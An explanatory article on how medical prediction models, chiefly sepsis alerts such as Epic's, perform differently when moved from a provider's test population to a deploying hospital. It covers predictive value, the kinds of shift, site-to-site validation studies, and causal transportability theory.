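# Who answers for distribution shift between a provider's tests and a deployer's setting

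## What can go wrong when a tested model meets a new population?

Distribution shift is any difference between the people and conditions on which one organisation tested a predictive model and those on which another later uses it. The difference may be in the inputs, the outcomes, or the relation between them. A test result depends on both the model and the population, so the same software can perform well in one hospital and badly in another. Statisticians, computer scientists and economists have studied the problem under different names, and regulators have had to decide which organisation should deal with it.

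Suppose a company develops a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection for which early treatment matters a great deal. The model computes a risk score from each patient's age, temperature, heart rate and laboratory results in the electronic record. When the score passes a set threshold, an alert appears on the nurse's screen. The alert passes the company's tests on past patients from several large teaching hospitals, and a smaller hospital elsewhere buys it. Within weeks, nurses there complain that most alerts are for patients who turn out not to have sepsis, and staff have begun to ignore them.

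The company is the provider, the organisation that develops a model and supplies it under its own name. The smaller hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model on its own patients. European law has its own definitions of both terms. The teaching hospitals' patients are the source population, and the smaller hospital's patients are the target population.

Each party has about half the information it would need to explain the complaints. The company knows how the model works, which patients it learned from, and how it scored on each subgroup in the tests. The hospital knows its patients, its equipment and what its staff do when an alert appears, and in time it learns who had sepsis. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes an incident in which this local knowledge mattered. A sepsis alert at a Nevada hospital led a charge nurse to order intravenous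 fluids for an elderly woman. Adam Hart, the nurse at the bedside, saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and refused, because her failing kidneys might not cope with the extra fluid. A physician raised her blood pressure with a drug instead. The danger came from the protocol that followed the alert, which an accuracy test of the model would not have covered.

### What the company's tests measured

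A company can report the quality of an alert in several ways, some of which hold up better than others in a new population. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the alert flags. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag. Both measures require knowing who has sepsis, but a nurse responding to an alert doesn't know that yet and needs to know how likely it is that the patient has sepsis. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, gives that likelihood. People easily confuse it with sensitivity. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a prostate cancer test that comes back positive for about 86% of men with the disease, which many readers wrongly take to mean that a positive result makes cancer almost certain.

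Calibration and AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC) both measure the score itself. A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so that among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 in 100 turn out to have sepsis. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking.

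AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when the probabilities are badly off. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every probability by 100 would leave AUC unchanged. Their worked example has a milder version of this problem. ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, was developed on data from patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. On 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, its AUC was 0.91, but 23% more of them had cancer than its probabilities implied.

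### How a fall in prevalence spoils the alert

Suppose the alert has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both places, and only the prevalence of sepsis differs, at 10% among the company's test patients and 2% at the hospital.

| Per 1,000 patients | Company's tests | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts (80% of those with sepsis) | 80 | 16 |
| False alerts (10% of those without) | 90 | 98 |
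| All alerts | 170 | 114 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 14% |

Nobody altered the model between the two columns. The hospital simply has a fifth as many septic patients to find, and slightly more patients without sepsis to flag by mistake. The general formula, which follows from Bayes' theorem and appears in another form in *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence*, is

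PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

To get back to 47% at the hospital with the same sensitivity, the alert would need a specificity of about 98%. The model's probabilities would also be too high. If it was well calibrated in the company's tests, a patient it puts at 50% would have only about a 16% chance of sepsis at the hospital. AUC would not change, so a company that reported only AUC would have given the hospital no warning.

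Gaps of this size are realistic. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) covers 198,494 hospital visits in one Massachusetts health system. It reports sepsis in 10.0% of patients admitted through the emergency department but in 2.2% of those admitted after an operation. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports sepsis rates from 2.2% to 7.1% across four American health systems.

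The calculation's less realistic assumption is that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat both as stable for practical purposes, but acknowledges that they can change with prevalence. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* states that they are stable only if nothing but disease status affects the test result. Sepsis models do not meet that condition. In the Massachusetts data, AUC was 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department and 0.84 for those admitted after an operation. Since AUC summarises sensitivity and specificity across all thresholds, these must have differed too. The drop from 47% to 14% therefore reflects the effect of prevalence alone. In a real hospital, other effects would accompany it, and some might counteract it.

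### Four kinds of shift

X stands for the inputs the model reads, and Y stands for whether the patient has sepsis. P(X) is the mix of inputs, and P(Y|X) is the chance of sepsis given particular inputs.

In covariate shift, P(X) differs between the two populations while P(Y|X) stays the same. The hospital's patients might be much older than the company's, but a 78-year-old with a given temperature and blood count has the same risk in both places. A model that has learned that risk correctly remains correct for those patients. But the company may have had too few 78-year-olds for the model to learn it well, and even if it did, the model's average performance changes with the mix of patients. For predicting sepsis within eight hours, Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.90 in the emergency department and 0.76 in intensive care. They attribute the gap to intensive-care patients all being at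 high risk, which makes them harder to rank.

The table shows prevalence shift. P(Y), the share of patients with sepsis, differs between populations, while P(X|Y), how patients with and without sepsis look in the data, stays the same.

In concept shift, the same inputs imply a different chance of the outcome. Prevalence shift has this effect too, so the label is most useful where a change in prevalence cannot account for the whole difference. The best-known hospital example is from April 2020, when the University of Michigan switched off a sepsis alert made by Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) explains that the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, because many feverish patients now had a virus.

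The rise in alerts that spring has a second possible explanation. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and total daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Hospitals had also cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which alone could explain the higher share. If so, much of the change was covariate shift. The study did not measure whether the alerts were accurate, so its results don't show how much each explanation contributed.

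Measurement shift arises when two places record the same condition differently. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Its performance dropped suddenly when the hospital changed its data-management software, because the new program stored identical measurements in a slightly different form. Places can also define outcomes differently. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same hospital visits and counted sepsis in 2.9%, 1.2% or 2.0% of them. The sepsis model's AUC was 0.89, 0.94 or 0.85 respectively, though the patients and scores were the same. If the company and the hospital define sepsis differently, their results can disagree even if their patients are alike.

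*Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) classifies shifts differently. It uses "population shift" for roughly what machine-learning researchers call covariate shift, "acquisition shift" for differences in scanners and protocols, and "annotation shift" for differences in labelling. It matches annotation shift with concept shift, though if the patients stay the same and only who receives the label "septic" changes, the shift is easier to understand as a measurement problem. Real cases seldom fit one label. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) judge that shifts in healthcare occur together more often than not.

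### Causal graphs and the notation do(x)

Butler and colleagues also show why noticing that the data differ is not enough. In their invented sepsis example, investigators at a second hospital notice that the inputs are distributed differently. They apply importance weighting, a standard correction for covariate shift that gives more weight to the original patients who resemble the new ones. Performance barely improves, because the two hospitals use different monitors that produce different readings for the same patient. The proper remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

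A causal graph makes such differences explicit. It represents each variable as a node and draws an arrow from one variable to another when the first directly influences the second. For the sepsis alert, a small part of the graph might run:

age → sepsis → body temperature → recorded temperature ← type of monitor

Missing arrows also represent assumptions. The lack of an arrow from the monitor to sepsis represents the assumption that a new monitor changes what is recorded but not the disease. The graph also shows which variable each difference between the hospitals directly affects: age for an older population, sepsis for a lower rate of infection, and recorded temperature for a new device. COVID-19 adds another arrow into body temperature. Sepsis still causes fever, but fever has become weaker evidence of sepsis because it now has another common cause. A graph with added marks wherever two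 populations may differ is called a selection diagram.

Graphs also help to separate predicting from intervening. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) treats a causal model as a set of equations, one for each variable. The notation do(x) stands for an intervention that replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. P(y|x) is the chance of outcome y among people who happen to have X = x, while P(y|do(x)) is the chance of y if someone set X to x for everybody.

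A treatment can lower the risk of death even when treated patients die more often than untreated ones. In a hypothetical hospital, half of all patients are gravely ill. Early antibiotics cut their risk of death from 40% to 30%, and cut the risk for everyone else from 4% to 3%. Doctors give early antibiotics to 90% of the gravely ill and 10% of the rest. The hospital's records show that 27.3% of treated patients die, compared with 7.6% of untreated ones, so the drug appears harmful. But 16.5% of patients would die if everyone received early antibiotics, and 22% would die if no one did. Treated patients die more often in the records because doctors gave the drug mostly to the gravely ill.

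The company's accuracy tests concern P(sepsis | alert), which is a prediction. The hospital presumably bought the system to save lives, and whether it does depends on how P(death | do(alert on)) compares with P(death | do(alert off)). That difference depends on the nurses, the protocol and the antibiotics as well as the model, so a high AUC does not show that the alerts reduce deaths.

### Internal and external validity

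Suppose the company went further and ran a randomised trial, switching the alert on for some wards and off for others. Social scientists would ask whether the alert really made the difference in the wards studied (internal validity) and whether the finding holds for other people, places and times (external validity). EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments, traces the idea of internal validity to the psychologist Donald Campbell in 1957. Random assignment greatly strengthens internal validity because chance alone decides which wards get the alert, but it does not ensure that a different hospital, with fewer nurses and less sepsis, would see the same benefit.

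Van Calster and colleagues define internal validation as testing a prediction model on data from the population it was developed on, and external validation as testing it on patients from another place, period or setting. A company can truthfully say that it has externally validated its alert at three hospitals and still have no evidence of how the alert performs at a fourth.

### Three questions to keep apart

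When the nurses complain, an argument about the alert can easily run three different questions together.

Whether the company's evidence carries over to this hospital depends on how the two populations differ and on which result is at stake. Under pure prevalence shift, where only the frequency of the condition differs, the AUC carries over but the positive predictive value does not, regardless of any contract or statute.

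The hospital can check how the alert performs on its own patients by running it silently, as Finlayson and colleagues suggest. The hospital computes scores without showing them to staff and later compares them with what happened to the patients. This takes time, because if 2% of patients have sepsis, the hospital must follow about 5,000 of them to observe 100 cases. The company cannot run this check without the hospital's data. For other checks, the hospital needs information from the company. For example, it can list its own monitors, but it cannot tell whether they match the ones used to collect the training data unless the company discloses them.

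Scientific American reports that hospitals often have to validate AI tools on their own, and Wong, Cao and colleagues call the rapid assessment and disabling of alerts a responsibility that health systems face. These sources describe current practice. Whether hospitals ought to do this work is a legal or moral question, and answering it requires a legal or moral premise. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) places the burden of evidence on the institution that relies on an inference about a person, and derives that burden from the principles of dignity, autonomy and privacy in a 2017 judgment of India's Supreme Court. Someone who rejects that premise could accept every statistic about the alert and still assign the duty to the company. Even if only the hospital can count its own sepsis cases, its contract may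 require the company to pay for the count.

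## How much does performance change from one site to another?

Several American health systems have done the kind of count that the nurses' hospital would need, all for Epic's sepsis model. Epic released version 2 of the model in 2022, and by August 2025 the company reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it. In the largest published test, Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The University of Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) each contributed one large academic hospital. Emory Healthcare in Atlanta contributed six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth in Cleveland contributed one safety-net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay.

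The model gives every adult patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The team collected these scores during everyday use between August 2023 and March 2025, and excluded any that came after a patient developed sepsis. All four sites used the same definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, which combines a suspected infection (a culture order and at least two doses of antibiotics) with worsening organ function. To make the results comparable, the team set each site's alert threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

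| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

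Epic had told the team that the AUC at its own three test sites was between 0.83 and 0.86. The AUC was slightly below that range at Michigan and above it at Emory and MetroHealth, so performance did not always drop outside Epic's test sites.

The threshold scores probably matter more to a hospital than the AUCs do. A threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory. Michigan would have missed more patients if it had used Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had more false alerts with Michigan's. These differences remained even though all four sites had first fine-tuned the model, adjusting its parameters to their own past patients. The study therefore cannot show how well the unadjusted model works.

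Epic advises that scores in the first hour are unreliable until a blood count is available, so the 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis in that window. They made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Counting them as missed lowers Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to about 42%. The speed of a hospital's laboratory therefore affects how many patients the alert can help, however good the model is.

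Showing staff the alerts may also have inflated the model's measured performance, because an alert might prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that form part of the definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues think this is less of a concern because sepsis rates stayed at their earlier levels and all four sites had already been using alerts from version 1. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running a locally trained version 2 in nine hospitals without showing staff the alerts. Using the same definition of sepsis, they found an AUC of 0.89 and, at 60% sensitivity, a positive predictive value of 20%, both within the ranges in the table.

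### Why a good AUC can come with a poor alert

MetroHealth had the best AUC of the four, yet only one in five of its alerts was for a patient with sepsis. OHSU had a lower AUC, but its positive predictive value was higher because sepsis was more common there. Prevalence affects predictive value but not AUC. Out of 1,000 encounters at MetroHealth, about 18 involve sepsis. The alert catches roughly 11 of them, but even with 96% specificity it flags about 40 of the other 982. If MetroHealth had OHSU's sepsis rate but kept its own sensitivity and specificity, its positive predictive value would be about 51%.

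Repeated scoring adds to the problem. The median patient at Michigan received 93 scores, and the table counts a patient as flagged if any score crosses the threshold. That is a reasonable way to measure whether the alert ever fires for patients who develop sepsis, but a nurse looking at an alert wants to know whether the patient is about to develop it. When Wong, Currey and colleagues judged each score by whether sepsis began within the next 12 hours, the AUC fell to 0.75–0.85, and staff would have had to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one case.

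Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared counting by patient with counting by prediction on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals in the Boston area. They ran version 2 silently, without local fine-tuning, and used the alert threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. The AUC was 0.86 and the positive predictive value was 14.5% when they counted by patient. When they counted by prediction, with an eight-hour horizon, the AUC was 0.62 and the positive predictive value was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

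Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting by patient makes the model look better. For patients with sepsis, their patient-level analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which ignored any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it used the highest score of the whole stay, but those stays were short (a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis), which left little time for a false alarm. To spare their staff, many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it fires. When the team simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because early false alarms silenced later, correct ones.

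The Boston study is only weak evidence that local fine-tuning adds little. The unadjusted model's patient-level AUC lies inside the range of the four fine-tuned sites, but the teams measured organ function and selected scores differently. The study is more informative about age. The AUC was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69, in the same hospitals and with the same software. A hospital with mostly elderly patients could therefore see a much lower AUC even if the model worked just as well within each age group.

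### What went wrong with version 1

The first version of Epic's sepsis model is a well-known example of a medical model performing worse at a new site. Healthcare Innovation reported that Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic gave its AUC as 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. The model generated alerts for 18% of hospitalisations but still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

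In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news article from the university's health policy institute, the co-author Karandeep Singh attributes the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's to how each side defined the onset and timing of sepsis, rather than to a difference between their sites. He said Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies and removed scores that came after a clinician had already intervened.

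So at least part of the fall in AUC was measurement shift. Applying the Michigan criteria at Epic's own three sites might have lowered the AUC there too. Without an AUC for Michigan under Epic's definition, it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to measurement shift.

Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses and would reduce false positives, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That is true, but a higher threshold would have missed at least as many cases as a lower one, and changing the threshold doesn't change the AUC.

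Tuttle and colleagues cite a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the AUC of version 1 in other studies. This range is a poor guide to how much performance varies between hospitals, because differences in method explain much of the extremes. According to Dutta and colleagues, the study that found 0.83 identified sepsis by diagnosis codes, and the one that found 0.47 included only predictions made before treatment began. Without that restriction, the second study's AUC was 0.62.

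Wong, Currey and colleagues offer a fairer comparison because they ran version 1 silently alongside version 2 and applied one definition throughout. Version 1's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four sites, a spread of 0.19, compared with 0.10 for version 2. Local fine-tuning may have narrowed the spread, but Epic had also replaced the old regression with a more flexible type of model, and the study cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

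### Do other predictions travel better?

Sepsis may be an unusually hard case. In *Auto-MD-bench* (October 2026), Zhou, Zou and colleagues had four AI agents develop medical prediction models and compared these with simple baseline models. On five tasks, the test patients came from a different cohort, period or hospital than the training patients. The table shows what share of their usual scores the baseline models and those built by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, kept on such patients.

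| Task | New population | Baseline | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer recurrence or death | Different cohort | 100% | 99% |
| Breast cancer death | Later years | 99% | 103% |
| Death in intensive care | New hospitals | 99% | 100% |
| Sepsis | New hospital | 52% | 52% |
| Sepsis, with 500 local patients added to training | New hospital | 65% | 67% |

From one site to another, the baseline's AUC for predicting deaths in intensive care fell from 0.871 to 0.868. For sepsis, the baseline's score fell from 0.381 to 0.199, and the scores of the agents' models fell to between 41% and 63% of their original values.

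The mortality and sepsis tasks differ in more than what the models predict. The mortality models were trained on data from many hospitals, in a database that covers 208, while the sepsis models were trained on data from a single hospital system. Zhou and colleagues also scored the mortality models by AUC, but scored the sepsis models with a measure that rewards timely alarms and penalises false and missed ones. That measure depends on the model's alarm threshold, and thresholds did not transfer well among the four Epic sites.

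The choice of test patients also affects the measured change in performance. The mortality comparison used the same test patients throughout and changed only the training data. In the sepsis comparison, the usual score covers patients from both hospital systems, but the new-hospital score covers only patients from the second, who may have been harder to predict. The fall of about half is therefore an uncertain measure of how much performance the models lose when used at a new hospital.

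Adding 500 local patients with known outcomes to the 20,336 in the training set raised the baseline's score from 0.199 to 0.248 and the Codex agent's from 0.231 to 0.299. Another agent, Autoresearch, scored slightly lower with the extra patients.

Training a model on data from more than one hospital doesn't guarantee that it will perform well at another, because it can learn to recognise the hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained neural networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34% of Mount Sinai's images and about 1% of the NIH's. The networks identified which hospital an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Because pneumonia was so much more common in the Mount Sinai images,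 sorting the images by hospital alone predicted it with an AUC of 0.861.

A network trained on images from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana, where the clue was useless. When the researchers balanced the training data so that pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the gap largely disappeared. This is stronger evidence about cause than the Epic studies can give, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and measured the effect. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that version 2 did worse at Michigan and OHSU because more of the sepsis there began in hospital, where it is harder to predict. That is plausible, but sepsis was also more common at those two sites, and their patients stayed longer and so received more scores each. Four sites are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

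### Different patients or a less reliable model?

A hospital that measures a fall in a model's performance would like to know whether its patients differ from the provider's or the model is less reliable than the provider's tests suggested. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues proposed a way to tell these explanations apart in *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (May 2026). They tried it on data from 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had received a new aortic valve through a catheter, 3.3% of whom died within 30 days. For each hospital in turn, they trained a model on 80% of the patients at the other four to predict these deaths, then tested it on the remaining 20% and on the patients at the hospital they had left out.

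To measure how familiar each new patient was, the team used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's data and then tries to reconstruct them. They trained it only on data from the original hospitals, so it reconstructs unusual patients less accurately than familiar ones. The team then recalculated the model's error at the new hospital, giving more weight to patients who resembled the original ones. If the gap in performance closes, the difference in patients explains it. If the gap remains, the model may have fitted quirks of its training data, or the same inputs may imply a different risk at the new hospital.

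Four of the five hospitals showed a gap. Reweighting shrank or removed it at three of them, but it remained at the fourth, Hospital 5. After reweighting, 2.8% of Hospital 5's patients died, compared with 3.4% at the other hospitals, so patients who looked alike in the data seem to have had different risks. No weighting by inputs can correct for that, so which test results carry over depends on the kind of shift.

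The Hospital 5 result is uncertain, though, because the hospital had only about 45 deaths, so chance could account for a good part of the difference. The team also measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for a death, 0 for survival). This score depends on how common deaths are. A model that gave every patient the average risk would score about 0.026 where 2.7% of patients die, as at Hospital 5, and 0.033 where 3.4% do, even though it would be no better at telling patients apart at one hospital than at the other.

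Reweighting is mostly useful to the provider, because it tests whether the model still works for patients like those it was built on. The deployer needs to know how the model performs on its own patients. To assess this, Azizmalayeri and colleagues split each hospital's patients into familiar and unfamiliar ones, without reweighting. Errors were markedly larger among the unfamiliar patients at all five hospitals, and these patients were a substantial share of the total at three. The team suggests that the other two could use the model unchanged if the software flagged unfamiliar patients and withheld its predictions for them.

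A provider could share the trained autoencoder without sharing any patient records. Because the autoencoder needs only inputs, a hospital could measure how much its patients differ from those in the training data before recording any outcomes. It would still not know whether similar patients carry the same risk in both groups.

### Hospitals outside the published studies

A hospital that has not tested a model can only guess at its performance from results elsewhere. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 studies of sepsis models and found an average AUC of 0.913, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933 for that average. The prediction interval, 0.660 to 0.983, is more useful to a hospital choosing a model because it estimates where the AUC of a comparable model would fall in a new setting.

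This interval mixes differences between hospitals with differences between models, because most of the studies tested their own models. It may also be too optimistic, because most of the studies tested their models on data from the same source as the training data, and where a study reported several models, Lee and colleagues could take the best-performing clinically relevant one. A check found no clear sign of publication bias, but only nine studies reported enough detail to be included.

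The hospitals that publish such tests are not a random sample. The three studies of version 2 described here cover 21 hospitals, all in health systems with the staff and data to run an evaluation, which many hospitals lack. Development economists use the term "site selection bias" for the error this can cause. Dutta and colleagues report results by type of hospital, and the AUC barely varied: 0.88 in academic hospitals, 0.90 in community hospitals and 0.89 in two critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. But those two hospitals had only 102 sepsis cases between them, and they shared a record system and a locally trained model with two of Boston's large academic centres, advantages that a small hospital buying the alert on its own does not have.

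## When does a causal finding carry over to another population?

A small hospital can eventually check the alert's accuracy from its own records, but it may have too few patients to run a convincing experiment on whether the alert saves lives. If the company has run a randomised trial at other hospitals, the small hospital would like to know what the results imply for its own patients.

Pearl and Bareinboim observe that writers on external validity had mostly listed threats, meaning things that can go wrong when someone applies a result elsewhere. They instead set out to state the assumptions under which a result carries over. Their theory of transportability starts from experimental results in a source population, observational data from a target population where nobody has run the experiment, and a causal graph that marks where the two populations may differ. An analyst can use these to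 work out whether the data are enough to compute the treatment's effect in the target and, if so, which formula to use.

### Selection diagrams

Each variable's equation in a causal model represents a mechanism. The theory assumes that the two populations share one graph but may differ in some mechanisms. A selection diagram adds selection nodes, written S, to that graph. Each S has an arrow into a variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations, or whose influences from outside the graph might differ. In a comparison of two cities, an S pointing at age stands for everything that makes one city's residents older than the other's. The analyst does not have to know what those factors are, only that they act on age.

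Leaving out a selection node is a stronger assumption than adding one, because a node only allows for a possible difference between the two populations, while its absence means that the mechanism is the same in both. An analyst who is unsure about a variable should therefore add a node, but each added node can make it harder to carry the result over. With a node on every variable, the trial contributes nothing, and the analyst can compute the effect only if the target population's own records are enough. Any use of the trial's results therefore depends on leaving some nodes out, and the analyst has to justify each omission with background knowledge.

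A variable can have different distributions in the two places even if the selection diagram has no selection node on it. If one city's residents are older, they will probably have worse health on average. The diagram may still have no selection node on health if people of the same age have the same chance of good health in both cities.

*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) lists the assumptions of the standard theory, some of which it relaxes: both populations have the same variables, the same graph and the same meaning of an intervention. The last assumption could easily fail for a sepsis alert. "Switching the alert on" is a different intervention in a hospital where it summons a rapid-response team than in one where it puts a message on a screen.

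### A difference in age

Pearl and Bareinboim explain the theory with a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York. X is the treatment, Y is the outcome, and Z is a third variable that differs between the cities. P stands for probabilities in Los Angeles and P* for those in New York. The goal is to estimate P*(y|do(x)), the chance of outcome y in New York if everyone there received treatment x.

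In the first example, Z is age, and New Yorkers are older. Age affects both who seeks treatment and how well people do. The diagram has a selection node on age but none on the outcome, which represents the assumption that people of the same age respond to the treatment the same way in both cities.

Suppose the treatment raises a health score by 2 points in younger people and by 10 points in older people. Half of the people in Los Angeles are older, so the average effect there is 6 points. In New York, 80% are older, so the average effect is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.4 points. The general version of this calculation is the basic transport formula:

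P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z)

The symbol Σ_z means summing over all values of z, here the age groups. The trial in Los Angeles supplies P(y|do(x), z), the result for each age group. A census of New York could supply P*(z), the share of people in each group. Nobody in New York has to receive the treatment, but the trial must have included people from every age group found there.

Demographers have reweighted by age for more than a century, and call this standardisation. The theory adds the conditions under which it is correct, which we find by deriving the formula one step at a time. Let S = s* mean that the population is New York's.

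1. P*(y|do(x)) = P(y|do(x), s*). This is what the selection node means.
2. = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z, s*) P(z|do(x), s*). This splits the population by age and is always valid.
3. = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P(z|do(x), s*). The city drops out of the first factor because, for people of a given age who receive a given treatment, knowing the city adds nothing to a prediction of the outcome.
4. = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P(z|s*). The treatment drops out of the second factor because it cannot change anyone's age.
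5. = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z). This rewrites P(z|s*) in the notation for New York.

The substantive assumptions enter at steps 3 and 4. Step 3 requires that, after the analyst deletes every arrow into X, the variables Z and X together block every path between S and Y, written (Y ⊥ S | Z, X) in the altered graph. Deleting those arrows represents the trial, where chance decided who received the treatment. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables that meets this condition S-admissible. Step 4 holds for anything the treatment cannot affect, such as a characteristic fixed before treatment.

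A path is any sequence of connected arrows, whichever way they point. Conditioning on a variable means comparing only people who have the same value of it. If an arrow on the path leaves a variable, conditioning on that variable blocks the path. A collider is a variable that two arrows on the path both point to. It blocks the path unless you condition on it or on something it influences. For example, the result of one coin toss doesn't help you predict the result of another. But if you learn that at least one of the two coins landed tails, and then see that the first landed heads, you know that the second landed tails.

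In the age example, conditioning on age blocks the path S → age → outcome. Hidden factors that affect both who seeks treatment and how well people do are not a problem, because the trial removed their influence on who was treated. For the same reason, as Pearl and Bareinboim (2011) note in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, a selection node that points only at the treatment makes no difference. The drug's effect needs no correction just because New York's doctors prescribe it more readily.

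### A difference in a mere proxy for age

In the second example, the data from both cities include language skills but not age. Language skills tend to improve with age but don't influence treatment or outcome. New Yorkers score higher, so it may seem natural to replace age with language skills in the transport formula.

Suppose half the people in each city are older and the treatment's effects are again 2 and 10 points, but New Yorkers acquire language skills at a younger age. In Los Angeles, 20% of younger people and 80% of older people have high scores. In New York, 70% of younger people and 90% of older people do.

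| | Los Angeles | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Share with high language scores | 50% | 80% |
| Effect among high scorers | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| Effect among low scorers | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Average effect | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The analyst knows the effects in Los Angeles and the share of high scorers in each city. Reweighting by language scores gives 0.8 × 8.4 + 0.2 × 3.6 = 7.44 points for New York, but the true average is 6. The Los Angeles result was right without any adjustment:

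P*(y|do(x)) = P(y|do(x))

Reweighting by language skills fails because a high scorer in New York is more likely to be young than a high scorer in Los Angeles, and response to the treatment depends on age. In the selection diagram, the path is S → language skills ← age → outcome. Language skills are a collider, so this path is blocked unless the analyst conditions on them, as reweighting does. Correcting for the difference in language skills therefore introduces an error, even though the difference is real and measured.

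Using the Los Angeles result unadjusted can also be wrong. Suppose instead that language skills depend on age in the same way in both cities, and New Yorkers score higher because 80% of them are older. The true effect in New York is then 8.4 points. The unadjusted Los Angeles result is 6, and reweighting by language scores raises it only to about 6.9, because a high score is only a rough sign of age. The selection node now points at age, which nobody has recorded, so no variable in the data can block the path from the selection node to the outcome.

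In both versions, the analyst sees that New Yorkers have higher scores but cannot tell why from the comparison. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is a causal notion and not a statistical one. Two causal explanations can fit the same records but require different formulas, so an analyst cannot choose the formula just by finding which variables have different distributions.

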